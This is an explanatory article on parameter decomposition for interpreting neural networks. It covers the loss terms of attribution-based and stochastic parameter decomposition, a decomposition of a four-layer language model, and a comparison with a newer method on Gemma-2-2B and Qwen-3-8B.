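Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model and relies on the idea that a network doesn't use all its knowledge on every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. If a component of the network's weights stores this fact, removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

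The difficulty is that one can split a table of weights in endless ways. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and the weights

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose every input to the layer is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). Splitting the table into its two columns gives two components, and every input needs both. But the table is also the sum of one component in which every weight is 2 and another with the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. For the input (1, 1), the first component produces the whole output of (4, 4) and the second produces nothing. For (1, −1), the second produces the whole output of (2, −2). The second way of splitting the table describes the layer better because each input needs only one component.

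Braun and colleagues derive three requirements from the minimum description length principle, and train the components with one loss term for each:

| Requirement | What the loss term penalises | Role in the description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components | makes it a description of this network |
| Minimality | difference between the network's output and the output from the few most important components | lets a short list of components account for each input |
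| Simplicity | the approximate total rank of the components in use | makes each component shorter to describe |

A table's rank is the number of independent patterns it contains. A rank-one table is the product of two lists, one giving the direction the component reads from its input and the other giving the direction it writes to its output. A full table of 768 × 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one table of the same size can be described with 768 + 3,072 = 3,840.

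This method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, recovered the known components of three toy models with only small errors. In the toy model of superposition, for example, each component corresponded to one feature. But every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the guess of how many components each input uses.

### Why removing parts at random matters

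*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems. Its components each have rank one and belong to a single weight table, so they are simple by design and no loss term is needed to make them so. Small added networks estimate each component's importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A component with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. Another loss term pushes the values of g towards zero, so researchers don't need to specify in advance how many components are in use.

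Removing components in random combinations rules out a trivial solution. As with SAEs, a decomposition could work as a lookup table, with one component for each training input that reproduces the right output when all the others are off. A last component could make up the difference between their sum and the original weights. This decomposition would be faithful and use only one component per input, but it would explain nothing. It fails when the components for other inputs are partly on, because they corrupt the output.

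This version recovered the components of all the toy models from the earlier paper and of two harder ones. It had no way yet to group the rank-one pieces into larger components when the right grouping is unknown.

### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) published the first decomposition of a whole language model, apart from the tables that turn tokens into activations and back. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version of the method still uses random removals, but it also searches for the combination of removals that would change the output most and trains the components to withstand it.

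They also added a penalty on how often each component is used. Suppose two unrelated jobs each come up on 1,000 inputs, never together, and a single rank-one component could do both. The penalty on importance is the same with one component or two, since there are 2,000 uses either way. The new penalty adds log₂(1 + n) for each use, where n is the number of times the component is used. The total is 2,000 × log₂ 2,001, or about 21,900, for one component doing both jobs and about 19,900 for two separate ones, so the penalty favours components with one job.

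The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 components but used about 10,000, of which 205 mattered for an average token. Those 205 contain up to about 790,000 numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the model's layers.

The number of components in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the room for components from half to four times the original amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In their comparison, transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feedforward block's output from its input, used more latents whenever more were available. SAEs have the same problem, so this stability is an important advantage of parameter decomposition.

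The components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a component. The components scored well only after Bushnaq and colleagues ignored weak activity.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a single such component. They changed its output so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, with little effect on most other text. They chose this example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better than this edit.

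The reconstruction is still rough. With only the important components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The comparable figure for the GPT-4 SAE was 10%, but that SAE replaced only one layer. A long enough search can also still find harmful removals. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components can therefore severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to these searches to require, since a long enough search can exploit slight interference from parts that hardly matter.

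A circuit's apparent size also depends on how strict the test is. A mild test left a circuit of 14 components to explain why the model closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >", but that circuit failed completely under the worst removals. For the same bracket predicted earlier in the text, the circuit that passed the strict test had 162 components. The circuits of Gao and colleagues passed only one test, which set everything outside the circuit to its average, so a stricter test might enlarge them too.

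The loss terms also don't measure quite the right description length. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that minimizing these terms shortens the description of the weights in use, while someone interpreting the network wants a short description of the computation, which also includes the non-linear steps between the weights. The researchers have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

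### Reaching larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single weight tables in much larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. They also decomposed all 72 tables in the layers of GPT-2 small. Their method learns SAE-like features and weight components together, so that each component is on only when its feature is. It trains the components to reproduce the table's own output, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep model than the final output does.

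These are the results of a test in which a language model picks the odd one out of five examples, where guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The older method was close to chance on the two larger models, although Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on only one table per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had applied it to a whole model. The components found by Cao and colleagues' method were also better for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the older method.

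Cao and colleagues left out the loss terms that make the components sum to the original weights and withstand arbitrary removals, because these terms had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components only have to reproduce a table's output on typical inputs, with an average of 32 active at a time out of tens of thousands. This is close to what an SAE does for activations, without the two requirements that were meant to tie the components to the network's own weights and rule out lookup tables.
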